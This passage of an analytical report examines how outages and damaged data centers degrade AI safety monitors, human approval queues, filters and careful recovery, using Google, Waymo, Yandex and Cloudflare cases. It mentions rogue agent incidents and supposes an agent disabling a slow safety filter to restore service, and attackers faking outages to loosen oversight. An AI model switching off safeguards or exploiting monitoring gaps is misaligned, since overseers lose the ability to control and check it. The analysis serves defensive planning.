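- Each has failed for its own separate reason. The probability of this for one monitor is (1−β)*q*, so for both it is ((1−β)*q*)².

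Adding the two gives

joint failure ≈ β*q* + ((1−β)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both monitors are down, and coincidences contribute 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly 11 times the 0.0001 that independence would give. If one monitor is down, the chance that the other is down too is about 11%, compared with 1% under independence.

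The table converts the model's results into hours a year, with *q* fixed at 0.01. The last column adds a third monitor, under the model's assumption that a shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two monitors: hours a year with both down | Three monitors: hours a year with all down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.9 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
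| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 88 | 88 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the time without any monitor roughly doubles. If one in ten does (β = 0.1), adding a third monitor cuts that time by less than an hour a year, while halving β to 0.05 with two monitors would cut it by more than four hours. A developer with two monitors would usually gain more by removing something the monitors share than by buying another of the same kind.

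Nobody has published a value of β for AI monitors, so the 0.1 here is only an illustration. The Google outage suggests that shared causes can be hard to spot in advance. It degraded a Palo Alto Networks service that looks for confidential data leaving a company's network, affecting customers in Asia, Europe and North America (Palo Alto Networks, *DLP(NGFW) Service Degradation*, 2025). On the same day, another of the company's services, which helps firewalls recognize applications, had a major outage in all regions that the company linked to Google's (Palo Alto Networks, *App-ID Cloud Engine (ACE)*, 2025). A business that bought its security from Palo Alto Networks and its computing from Google might reasonably have thought of them as separate. Neither notice specifies whether the checks failed open or closed.

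Companies that sell monitoring tools can also lose service when their infrastructure provider fails. In October 2025, such a failure disrupted some services at Grafana, whose products include monitoring tools. Grafana's *Service Degradation due to Infrastructure provider operational issue* (2025) lists effects including interrupted test runs and blocked software downloads, so this is a mild example.

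Distance between sites helps against fire and flood, but it did not stop Google's faulty policy from reaching every region within seconds. Sites must be far apart for distance to help against physical attack. The Russian security news site SecurityLab points out in *Третий ЦОД за четыре дня* (2026) that separate power and cooling do not protect two neighboring sites from an event that reaches both.

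The beta-factor model also handles deliberate attacks poorly. Engineers estimate β from past failures, most of which were accidents, so a company whose monitors have never failed together in peacetime may arrive at a very low figure. That figure does not apply when someone sets out to destroy both monitors.

### What investigators lose with the logs

Losing a monitor need not mean losing the evidence. If the logs survive, staff can run the repaired monitor over them afterwards. In the worked example, the five sites together send the monitor 10 million requests an hour. If it can check 12 million, it has 2 million an hour to spare for old requests and would need

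240 million ÷ 2 million = 120 hours

to clear the backlog. Staff would then learn of a dangerous exchange up to six days after it happened. That is too late to prevent the harm, but it may be early enough to block the user responsible or to correct an agent's work before others build on it.

Google's customers faced a small version of this task on the day of the outage. A Google community manager warned users of the company's security products that some incoming data might have been affected, and that they might have to reload whatever their systems had recorded between 10:51 a.m. and 1:45 p.m. (matthewnichols, 2025, *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*). Reloading works only if the original systems still have their copies, which they usually do after a software fault. A fire may destroy the originals along with the log store if both are in the same building.

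The Yandex strikes caused the loss of some cloud customer data that Yandex could not restore. It is unclear whether that data included records of what AI models had done. Customers may well back up such logs less carefully than their sales records, since they seldom need the logs until something has gone wrong.

Suppose an agent with access to a company's customer database keeps working through a 24-hour monitoring outage, and a week later the data turns up for sale. Full logs would show which files the agent opened, who told it to and where it sent them. Without logs, investigators can't tell whether the agent acted on its own, a user misused it or a thief took advantage of the confusion. Since each explanation calls for a different remedy, the company may have to retrain the model, ban the user and change the passwords. It may also have to warn every customer, because it can't establish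 which records were taken.

Incomplete logs can also be misleading. If logging resumes after the agent has finished misbehaving, the logs will show the model behaving normally, and an investigator who doesn't know about the gap may rule the agent out. The time and extent of the gap are therefore worth recording somewhere the same event cannot destroy.

### How often a gap does harm

Gaps in monitoring matter because agents sometimes misbehave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases involving its own agents by mid-October 2026.

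A skeptic can reply that most unmonitored hours pass without harm. Nearly all requests are innocent, the model keeps the restraint it learned in training, and a monitor that is down for an afternoon would probably have found nothing serious in that time. On this view, the 240 million unchecked requests pose only a small risk despite their number, and shutting down a useful service to avoid it would be an overreaction.

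The reply is largely right for short gaps. Suppose a developer's agents cause one serious incident every 20 days on average, at random times. A three-hour gap would have less than a 1% chance of including an incident, and a 24-hour gap about a 5% chance. Even if an incident did happen during the gap, a working monitor might have missed it.

At the same rate, a monitor that stayed down for longer, such as the three weeks of Yandex's emergency, would miss about one serious incident. The assumption that incidents happen at random times is also less plausible in a long emergency, because staff are busy, agents may be doing unfamiliar repair work with unusual permissions, and people who want to misuse a model have had time to find out that the monitor is down.

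The skeptic's claim is also hard to check. Companies know that a monitored hour passed without serious harm because they have the monitor's record. For an unmonitored hour, they have to rely on logs, if those survived, or on the absence of complaints. Some harms, such as a deleted database, produce complaints quickly, but others, such as a copied file or help with a weapon, may produce none for months.

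## Human supervisors overwhelmed during an outage

Even if every monitoring system keeps working during an outage, the people who answer the alarms may not keep up. In the best-documented example, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the streets while they waited for remote staff to respond. The failure was in the city's power grid, not at a computing site, so the case is only an analogy for damage to a data center, but it is direct evidence of what can happen when hundreds of AI systems need human help at once.

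### The San Francisco blackout

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a person and waits for the answer before crossing.

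Staff usually answer requests quickly. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and the staff fell behind. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all the stops, but someone had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also says more than 1,500 cars stalled, apparently mistaking stops for cars.

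*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

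Waymo's overload also made work for the city's emergency dispatchers. They received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis, but dispatchers still had to call Waymo's hotline 31 times. Those calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

The backlog doesn't account for all the problems. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025. Suspending the service didn't end the trouble at once, because it stopped new rides but didn't move cars that were already stuck. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

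### How the backlog grows

A simple queue shows how a team that looks well staffed can fall hours behind. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes two minutes. Each person can answer 30 an hour, so the team can answer

20 × 30 = 600 requests an hour.

Suppose also that the team supervises 3,000 cars or AI agents, each of which normally sends one request every ten hours. That makes 300 requests an hour, half of what the team can handle. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly number is about √300, or 17, so the team would practically never receive more than 600 requests in an hour.

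An outage makes the requests depend on one another, because every unit meets the same problem at the same time. If each now sends a request every two and a half hours, 1,200 arrive in an hour. After three hours, 3,600 have arrived, the team has answered 1,800, and 1,800 are waiting. If staff answer in order of arrival, the next request has to wait

1,800 ÷ 600 = 3 hours.

Even if requests then fall back to 300 an hour, the team needs another six hours to clear the backlog.

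The table shows how the result changes with the size and speed of the team, keeping the surge at 1,200 requests an hour.

| Team during the surge | Requests answered in an hour | Requests waiting after three hours | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, two minutes each | 1,200 | Few | A few minutes |
| 20 people, two minutes each | 600 | 1,800 | 3 hours |
| 15 people, two minutes each | 450 | 2,250 | 5 hours |
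| 10 people, two minutes each | 300 | 2,700 | 9 hours |
| 20 people, one minute each | 1,200 | Few | A few minutes |

A team of 40 could keep up, but its members would be busy only a quarter of the time on an ordinary day, which makes the expense hard to justify. Halving the time spent on each request would, in theory, work equally well at no extra cost. But this is more dangerous because people would approve requests they had barely read, while the lack of a queue would make supervision seem to be working.

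If staff sort requests by urgency, they could answer a few urgent ones almost immediately even while the rest wait for hours, because with 20 people at work, someone becomes free every six seconds on average. But urgent requests can be hard to identify. A request from a car at a dark signal may look the same whether or not an ambulance is behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor sorting made Waymo's delays worse. Smith also points out that some cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

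Industrial control rooms have a similar problem with alarms. In 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed hours later. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can investigate a fault in that time, so the operators had little chance of picking out the important alarms from the rest.

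### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. In the example above, the backlog grows by ten requests a minute, so it would be 50 if an alert went off after five minutes and 600 if a manager noticed only after an hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

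Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. It told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize problems.

Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car. However, its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 people were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, but the queue example shows why a normal day is a poor test of staffing.

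California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and allow the DMV to limit the size of a fleet. They would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but a car that can't move without help could still block the road after the company answers the call and tells the car to leave.

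On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, in the traffic after a fireworks display, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the controls first responders use to move the cars by hand had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The DMV was phasing in parts of its rules over several months, so the July 4 incident was not a fair test of them.

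The California Public Utilities Commission did less. In May it asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, found the answer responsive, and approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission rejected the objection as outside the scope of its review (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Francisco had asked the commission to require emergency plans and joint exercises. In September, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new rules on matters such as airports and permit exemptions, but not on emergency planning.

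State legislators went further with a bill on driverless cars, which became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The version sent to the governor included statewide standards for remote operations and stronger communication with first responders. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* had criticized one version for requiring a staffing ratio of at least one to three. If that means one person for every three cars, Waymo would need about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, which would be an expensive way to prevent a backlog that arises a few times a year.

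### AI agents and the people who approve their work

Businesses can require an AI agent to get human approval before it does something risky, such as making a payment or deleting files. Suppose 3,000 agents use the same database and a fire destroys it. Each agent may then need a person to decide whether it should wait, use an older copy or abandon its task. This is the same problem as with the robotaxis, except that an agent's request may take a person much longer than two minutes to understand.

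A supervisor's answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If an agent asks to restart a server and gets approval three hours later, an engineer may already have restarted the server and put it back into service. Restarting it again would then cause a second outage. Approvals should therefore expire, although agents would then have to ask again, which lengthens the queue.

Waymo's remote assistants were overwhelmed during San Francisco's blackout in December, even though they seem to have been available. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. If that was also true in December, the blackout would not have kept them from working.

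An AI developer may lose supervisors if its own site burns. The fire could destroy the login system that staff elsewhere need, or force on-call staff to evacuate. Managers may want the engineers who can still work to restore the service rather than supervise. In the table, the wait rises from three hours to nine when a team of 20 loses half its members.

Smith raises the worse possibility that the blackout could also have cut all wireless communication. No remote help could then have reached the robotaxis, however many staff were available, and the cars would have needed something safe to do on their own.

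### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when nobody can supervise it. For driverless cars, the nearest established term is "minimal risk condition", from the SAE J3016 standard for classifying driving automation. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum requirement to it. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard, for cars that need a human to take over, rather than level 4, for cars that don't.

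A car that waits at a dark signal fails closed, which protects its passengers and the crossing traffic but not a patient waiting for the ambulance stuck behind it. Parking at the side of the road would be better for everyone, but like any safe state, it is of little use if the system needs help from an unavailable supervisor to reach it.

An agent halted halfway through a database change is harder to make safe. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new system and deleting each original after copying it. If it stops partway, neither system has a full list of customers. Databases can prevent this for small jobs by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a long task may involve several companies' systems, and undoing a database change doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email that the agent has already sent.

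A better safe state for the agent is to finish or undo its current step, record where it stopped and start nothing new. This means it works unsupervised for a few more seconds or minutes, so someone has to decide beforehand which steps are small enough to allow that. The order of the steps also affects how safely the agent can stop. If it copies every customer record and checks the copies before deleting anything, it can stop at any point during the copying without losing a record.

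### People who depend on a stopped service

Some medical services cannot stop at any point without causing harm. After the drone strikes on Yandex in October 2026, people in Russia had trouble with continuous glucose monitors, which warn people with diabetes when their blood sugar is too high or too low. Very low blood sugar can lead to coma or death.

Sinocare, which makes the iCan glucose sensors, warned on October 11 that users might be unable to activate new sensors and that its apps might fail, according to The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026). Nightscout.online, which lets parents follow a child's readings during the school day, had been down since October 8. Missing readings can also stop automated insulin systems, which use the readings to set the dose. The Insider collected complaints from users but reported no injuries.

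These were ordinary data services, not AI models, but they show what a fallback needs. Sinocare told patients to leave working sensors in place and use a blood glucose meter until the service returned. That is reasonable for an adult who is awake and has a meter, but much worse for a parent monitoring a child from work, and a meter can't sound an alarm overnight.

The authorities had put the iCan sensors on a list of services meant to keep working when Russia restricts mobile internet. This could keep the sensors connected, but it didn't help when the computers they relied on had stopped.

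Less specialized services can be essential too. Meduza reported that one of the Yandex Pay users cut off from their money had "no money for food". Smith made a similar point to ABC7 San Francisco about keeping robotaxis off the road in difficult conditions, saying that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

An AI developer that plans to fail closed needs to know which customers have no substitute for its model. A clinic that uses the model to summarize patients' notes can go back to reading the full notes, provided it still has them and enough staff to read them. If the clinic uses the model to decide which emergency calls to answer first, it needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over within seconds.

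### Whether more autonomy is the remedy

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request human confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and after the blackout it updated the cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively". There is a good case for this change, because if people almost always approve the requests, they add only a little safety in normal times but cause long delays in an emergency. The cars handled thousands of dark signals that day, and Waymo says that without an expert review of each stop it can't be certain that the help was always needed.

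The risk of cutting requests depends on how often staff would have refused them. Suppose staff would refuse one request in 200. In the queue example, cutting requests by 80% would reduce the surge from 1,200 an hour to 240, which the team could easily handle. Over three hours, however, 2,880 decisions would go ahead without a human check. If those were no safer than the rest, staff would have refused about 14 of them. A system that can tell which decisions are doubtful would do better, but a developer can't assume that the system will be able to do this in conditions it has rarely met.

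Fourteen bad decisions could still do less harm than 1,800 stopped cars, but perhaps not if each was an agent's decision to delete hospital records.

Waymo's cars have also made the mistake of continuing to drive in unusual conditions. In 2026 the company recalled cars because they could drive at speed through freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. In November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and ordered them off California's freeways, after what Waymo described as encounters with construction zones (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). These problems show that a car can be wrong about when it needs help. Nothing links them to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, so they are not evidence that those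 changes were a mistake.

Marking a whole region as blacked out is a compromise between asking for confirmation every time and never asking. If a person marks the region, that one decision can replace hundreds of confirmations. The same could work for AI agents. An engineer who knows that a database has burned down could tell all 3,000 agents at once to pause or use the backup. A wrong decision would then affect all of them, so the engineer should spend far more than two minutes on it.

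Automatically letting agents act with fewer approvals when their supervisors are unreachable is risky because it gives anyone who wants less oversight of the agents a reason to cause or fake an outage. This exception is easier to justify when it covers only the steps an agent needs to reach its safe state.

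## Scarce computing power and hurried recovery

A developer that loses a site has fewer chips to divide between its safeguards and its customers. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 70 to answer customers. It uses the other 30 to run monitors and filters, test new models, support safety research and train the next model. Then a fire destroys 30 units. Customer demand still requires 70, so serving every customer would leave nothing for the other work.

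Managers can turn some customers away or drop work that customers don't see, such as testing. Turning customers away loses money the same day, while skipping a test may cost nothing for months.

### How the price of a filter affects the choice

A filter has to check every request, so the computing power it uses grows with the service. If it adds 24% to the computing power needed to serve customers, the developer in the example needs 0.24 × 70 = 16.8 units for it. If it adds 1%, the developer needs only 0.7 units. Dropping the filter therefore frees a lot of computing power in the first case and almost none in the second.

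Let *C* be the units left after the fire, *D* the units needed to answer everyone without a filter, and *h* the filter's added cost as a fraction of *D*. With the filter on, the developer can serve this share of requests, up to a maximum of 100%:

share served = *C* ÷ (*D* × (1 + *h*)).

The table applies this to fires of different sizes, with *D* fixed at 70 and every remaining unit spent on customers and the filter.

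| Units left after the fire | Served with no filter | Served with a 1% filter | Served with a 24% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 70 | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| 50 | 71% | 71% | 58% |

With 90 units left, the developer can serve everyone with either filter. With 70 left, it would have to refuse about one request in five to keep the 24% filter, which a company would find painful, but only one in a hundred to keep the 1% filter, which few customers would notice.

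These percentages are close to real ones. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", filters aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, increased the computing power needed by 23.7% in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the replacement adds about 1% when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the extra computation and the refusals of harmless requests "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. The computing power a filter needs thus affects whether a developer uses it, even when no computing site has been damaged.

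Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe, a small calculation on the numbers a model already produces while writing its answer, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges get a second check, which takes more computing and includes a separate classifier model. In related work, Anthropic found that using a small Claude model to filter a larger one increased the computing needed by about 25%. Its best method of reusing the larger model's own calculations added only as much computing as one layer of a large model, which has dozens of layers.

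Another advantage of the probe is that a fire that destroys it will probably stop the model too, because the probe works on the model's internal numbers and so presumably runs on or near the same chips. The separate classifier can still fail while the model runs, and the developer must then decide what to do with the exchanges that the probe flags.

Neither option is attractive. The first stage is designed to flag too much, because the second stage normally clears most of the flagged exchanges. An earlier version of the system by Cunningham and colleagues, which used a small classifier instead of a probe, sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing all of that traffic would block roughly 200 times as many exchanges as the finished system, which flags 0.05%. Letting it all through would skip the second check for the exchanges that looked most suspicious.

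The 1% figure also covers only one kind of safeguard. Monitoring an AI agent may require following hours of its work on a company's systems, which could take much more computing power than screening a chat. Tests before release and safety research need their own chips, and more efficient filters don't reduce that need.

### How developers ration chips in ordinary times

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to learn how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never came close to that share. OpenAI's leaders set computing budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. They disbanded the team less than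 a year after announcing it.

Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Even 5% would be more than twice the share the New Yorker reported. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering its safety work in general, which could include work outside this team.

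The case is only weak evidence about what would happen to monitors after a fire, because refusing chips to researchers doesn't switch off a filter, but it is better evidence about what would happen to research. The team lost out when OpenAI could plan its budgets months ahead, whereas a developer that had just lost a third of its chips would have to divide up the rest in hours. Kahn's sources also said that the departure of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. In an emergency, it may matter a great deal whether anyone responsible for safety helps decide who gets the remaining chips.

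Chips remained scarce in 2026. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations" were about who gets computing power. Anthropic limited customers' use at peak hours and scheduled training around those hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

The shortage had visible effects. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the Claude API, which connects businesses' software to Claude, worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, with about 23 hours of downtime. The usual cloud standard of 99.99% would have allowed 13 minutes. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for other products, and its finance chief said the company was choosing which projects to shelve.

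These cuts fell on customers and products, which is somewhat reassuring. Neither outlet reports that a company switched off a safeguard to save chips. But outsiders would have trouble noticing if one had, whereas they notice an outage or the end of an app immediately.

Scheduling work around peak hours could also help after a fire. If the 70 units in the example are the daytime peak, and customers need only 40 for eight hours each night, the developer has 30 units free during those hours for tests and research. That restores a third of the computing time its other work had before the fire. Tests can wait until night if the developer delays the new model's release until they are done, but filters can't, because they have to check a request before the answer goes out.

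Operators could also rent replacement chips, but this may be expensive. According to The Decoder, the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months, to $4.08. At that price, renting 10,000 of them would cost about $29 million a month, if that many were available.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Restoring power does not always end the shortage. In an example from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a service that can handle about 300 requests a second is receiving 280. A brief fault slows it down, and customers' programs time out and resend their requests. The service now receives 560 requests a second, half of them repeats, so it stays overloaded even after engineers fix the fault.

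Researchers call this a metastable failure. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. In a simulation described in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the request queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had fallen.

Waiting may therefore not help, and operators have to break the loop, for example by load shedding (deliberately dropping some work so that the rest can continue). If every request still arrives twice, the service in the example can handle at most 150 original requests a second. Operators would have to turn away nearly half of the usual 280 until the queue clears and programs stop resending requests.

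Such failures are fairly common among large outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 cases at 11 organizations, including Google, Microsoft's cloud and Spotify, and a finding that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. At the messaging company Slack in 2022, a cache, which stores copies of frequently used data, stopped supplying enough of them. More requests then went to the database and overloaded it, so the cache couldn't refill from it. Similarly, Google's recovery in June 2025 was slow because programs overloaded their shared database as they restarted.

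These cases involve ordinary cloud services, but a filter for an AI model could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the filter slows down and the servers running the model resend each exchange to it. The model still works, customers are waiting, and the engineers can see that the filter is causing the outage. Letting requests skip the filter would end the outage within minutes. It would be safer to turn away half the customers until the filter recovers, but someone would have to be willing to make that decision.

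The engineers may also misread the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) points out that some important metastable incidents do not appear as overload, so adding chips or turning away customers may not fix them.

### Restoring a service in the right order

In a careful recovery, engineers restore the model's weights and settings, reconnect its safeguards, test the whole system, and then readmit users. Haste can cause a different error at each step, and a service with any of these errors may look normal to its customers.

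The weights are usually the easier part of the first step. They don't change unless the developer retrains the model, so an old copy works as well as a new one. The settings, such as which requests a filter blocks and which accounts are banned, change much more often. Suppose the developer tightened a filter on the 20th, but the only surviving copy of the settings dates from the 1st. Restoring that copy brings back the looser filter and readmits everyone banned since the 1st. To catch this, engineers need to compare the restored settings with a list of recent changes, which takes time and is possible only if the list survived.

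Reconnecting the safeguards is harder when the usual login system is down. Engineers may create emergency accounts with wide powers, or suspend a rule that two people must approve a change. Both can be sensible for a few hours. If nobody closes the accounts afterwards, a thief or a careless employee could still use them weeks later. Engineers may also disconnect a filter to check whether it is causing a fault, then move on to the next fault without reconnecting it.

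AI agents could make this step faster and riskier. An agent that can read thousands of error messages and change settings would be very useful to an exhausted team. But an agent told to get the service running, with permission to change anything, could do so by switching off a slow filter. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the agent repair the model's servers but not change the safeguards' settings, although a person must then repair the safeguards.

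Engineers can easily skip testing the filter and alarms because the service already seems to work. An ordinary question won't show whether the filter is running, since the model will answer it either way. Engineers have to send requests that the filter should block, and trigger an alarm to see whether a person receives it. Otherwise, these safeguards won't be tested until somebody makes a dangerous request.

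Engineers should readmit users gradually, because readmitting everyone at once can overload the service again and exposes every request to any error that the tests missed. Suppose the full service receives 10 million requests an hour. If engineers readmit 5% of users and find a broken filter after an hour, 500,000 requests have gone unchecked instead of 10 million. The other 95% of users have waited an extra hour, which is a serious problem if some of them had no substitute for the service.

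### Websites that bypassed their own protection

The clearest case of companies dropping safeguards to get back online came during the Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025. Cloudflare filters traffic for roughly 20% of websites, and a software fault made websites that relied on it unreachable. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to Bot Management, a part of its system that helps websites deal with automated visitors. A file used by Bot Management had doubled in size.

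Some of them got back online by sending visitors around Cloudflare, but this also removed the rest of Cloudflare's protection, including its filter against common attacks on web applications. Aaron Turner, a security expert at IANS Research, told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile sites seemed to have done this during a window of about eight hours. Turner thought some criminal groups had probably noticed. One company he was working with had recorded a huge increase in traffic and was still trying to separate attacks from noise.

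The outage made these websites' protection fail closed, and people then made it fail open by hand. The same could happen at an AI developer that designs its service to stop when a filter breaks. The design works only if managers who are losing customers can't override it, or choose not to.

Turner's estimate is one person's impression, and he named no sites and gave no count. Krebs on Security doesn't report a confirmed break-in during the window. Many other customers couldn't leave Cloudflare because the portal they needed to make the change was also down. The case shows that companies will give up protection to keep their sites available, but it is poor evidence of how much harm follows.

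Long-standing protection may also weaken the systems behind it. Turner pointed out that website developers might have written less careful code because Cloudflare had been stopping the attacks. Similarly, an AI developer with good filters might have put less effort into training its model to refuse, and would discover the weakness only when the filters were gone.

Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as what they had turned off, who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them. An AI developer could ask the same questions after a fire, but would need notes kept during the emergency to answer them.

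### Accidents when chemical plants restart

Chemical plants have much longer experience of restarting dangerous systems. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that accidents happen five times more often during startup than in normal operation. The estimate is old, appearing in a 1995 guide that took it from a 1992 survey of large property losses. CSB also cites a 2010 study of oil refining, in which 50% of incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

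Those events take up little of a plant's life, so an hour of them is much more dangerous than an ordinary hour. If they took up 5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ratio would be

(0.50 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.95) = 19.

CSB's own investigations give a lower share. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), three of the 38 major incidents CSB investigated between 1998 and 2005, or about 8%, happened while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people. The count leaves out shutdowns, which partly explains the gap between 8% and 50%. Even 8% could be well above the share of time that plants spend starting up.

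Some of the danger in restarting a plant is specific to chemical plants, where temperatures and pressures take time to settle. AI models have no equivalent. Other causes that AIChE lists would also apply to a data center. Staff restart some plants so rarely that they have little practice, and they may have worked long hours during the shutdown. They may also be under pressure to resume production.

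Physical disruption can also make recovery riskier. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2005) warned plants along the Gulf Coast to take special care when restarting, in part because operators run many normally automatic systems by hand during a restart. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a plant that regained electricity after a two-hour outage in 1998 but had no steam for another ten hours. Tarry oil cooled in the pipes and began to solidify, and when the steam returned, operators couldn't inject it by the normal route. The instructions assumed the plant was in its usual condition, which the outage had changed.

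An AI service can also change while it is off. Security certificates expire, and an agent that stopped halfway through a task may resume it after a customer has finished it by hand. Instructions written for a quick restart may not cover these problems.

The CSB case most like a skipped filter test is the 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia, which killed two people. The company was restarting a unit after a long outage during which it had upgraded the control system. It had not applied its standard safety review to the new controls, tested and calibrated the equipment, or trained operators adequately. The outage was planned, so the company had more time to prepare than it would have had after a fire. Based on its startup investigations, CSB advises never bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting, a rule AI developers could adopt almost unchanged.

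### Replacement hardware and abandoned drives

A shortage of chips can last much longer than the first repairs. The Insider relayed a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about the drone strikes on Yandex in October 2026, in which an industry source said replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. The source said Yandex would have to buy through several channels, including from abroad, to replace its losses faster. Other people in the market thought it would be nearly impossible to get large quantities of servers before the end of the year.

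Sanctions on Russia make Yandex an extreme case, and an American developer would have more sellers to choose from. But even a wait of two or three months would change the effects of rationing. Managers might suspend safety research for a week without much effect, but if the suspension lasts six months, researchers may leave, and the company may release several models without the work that would have informed their safeguards.

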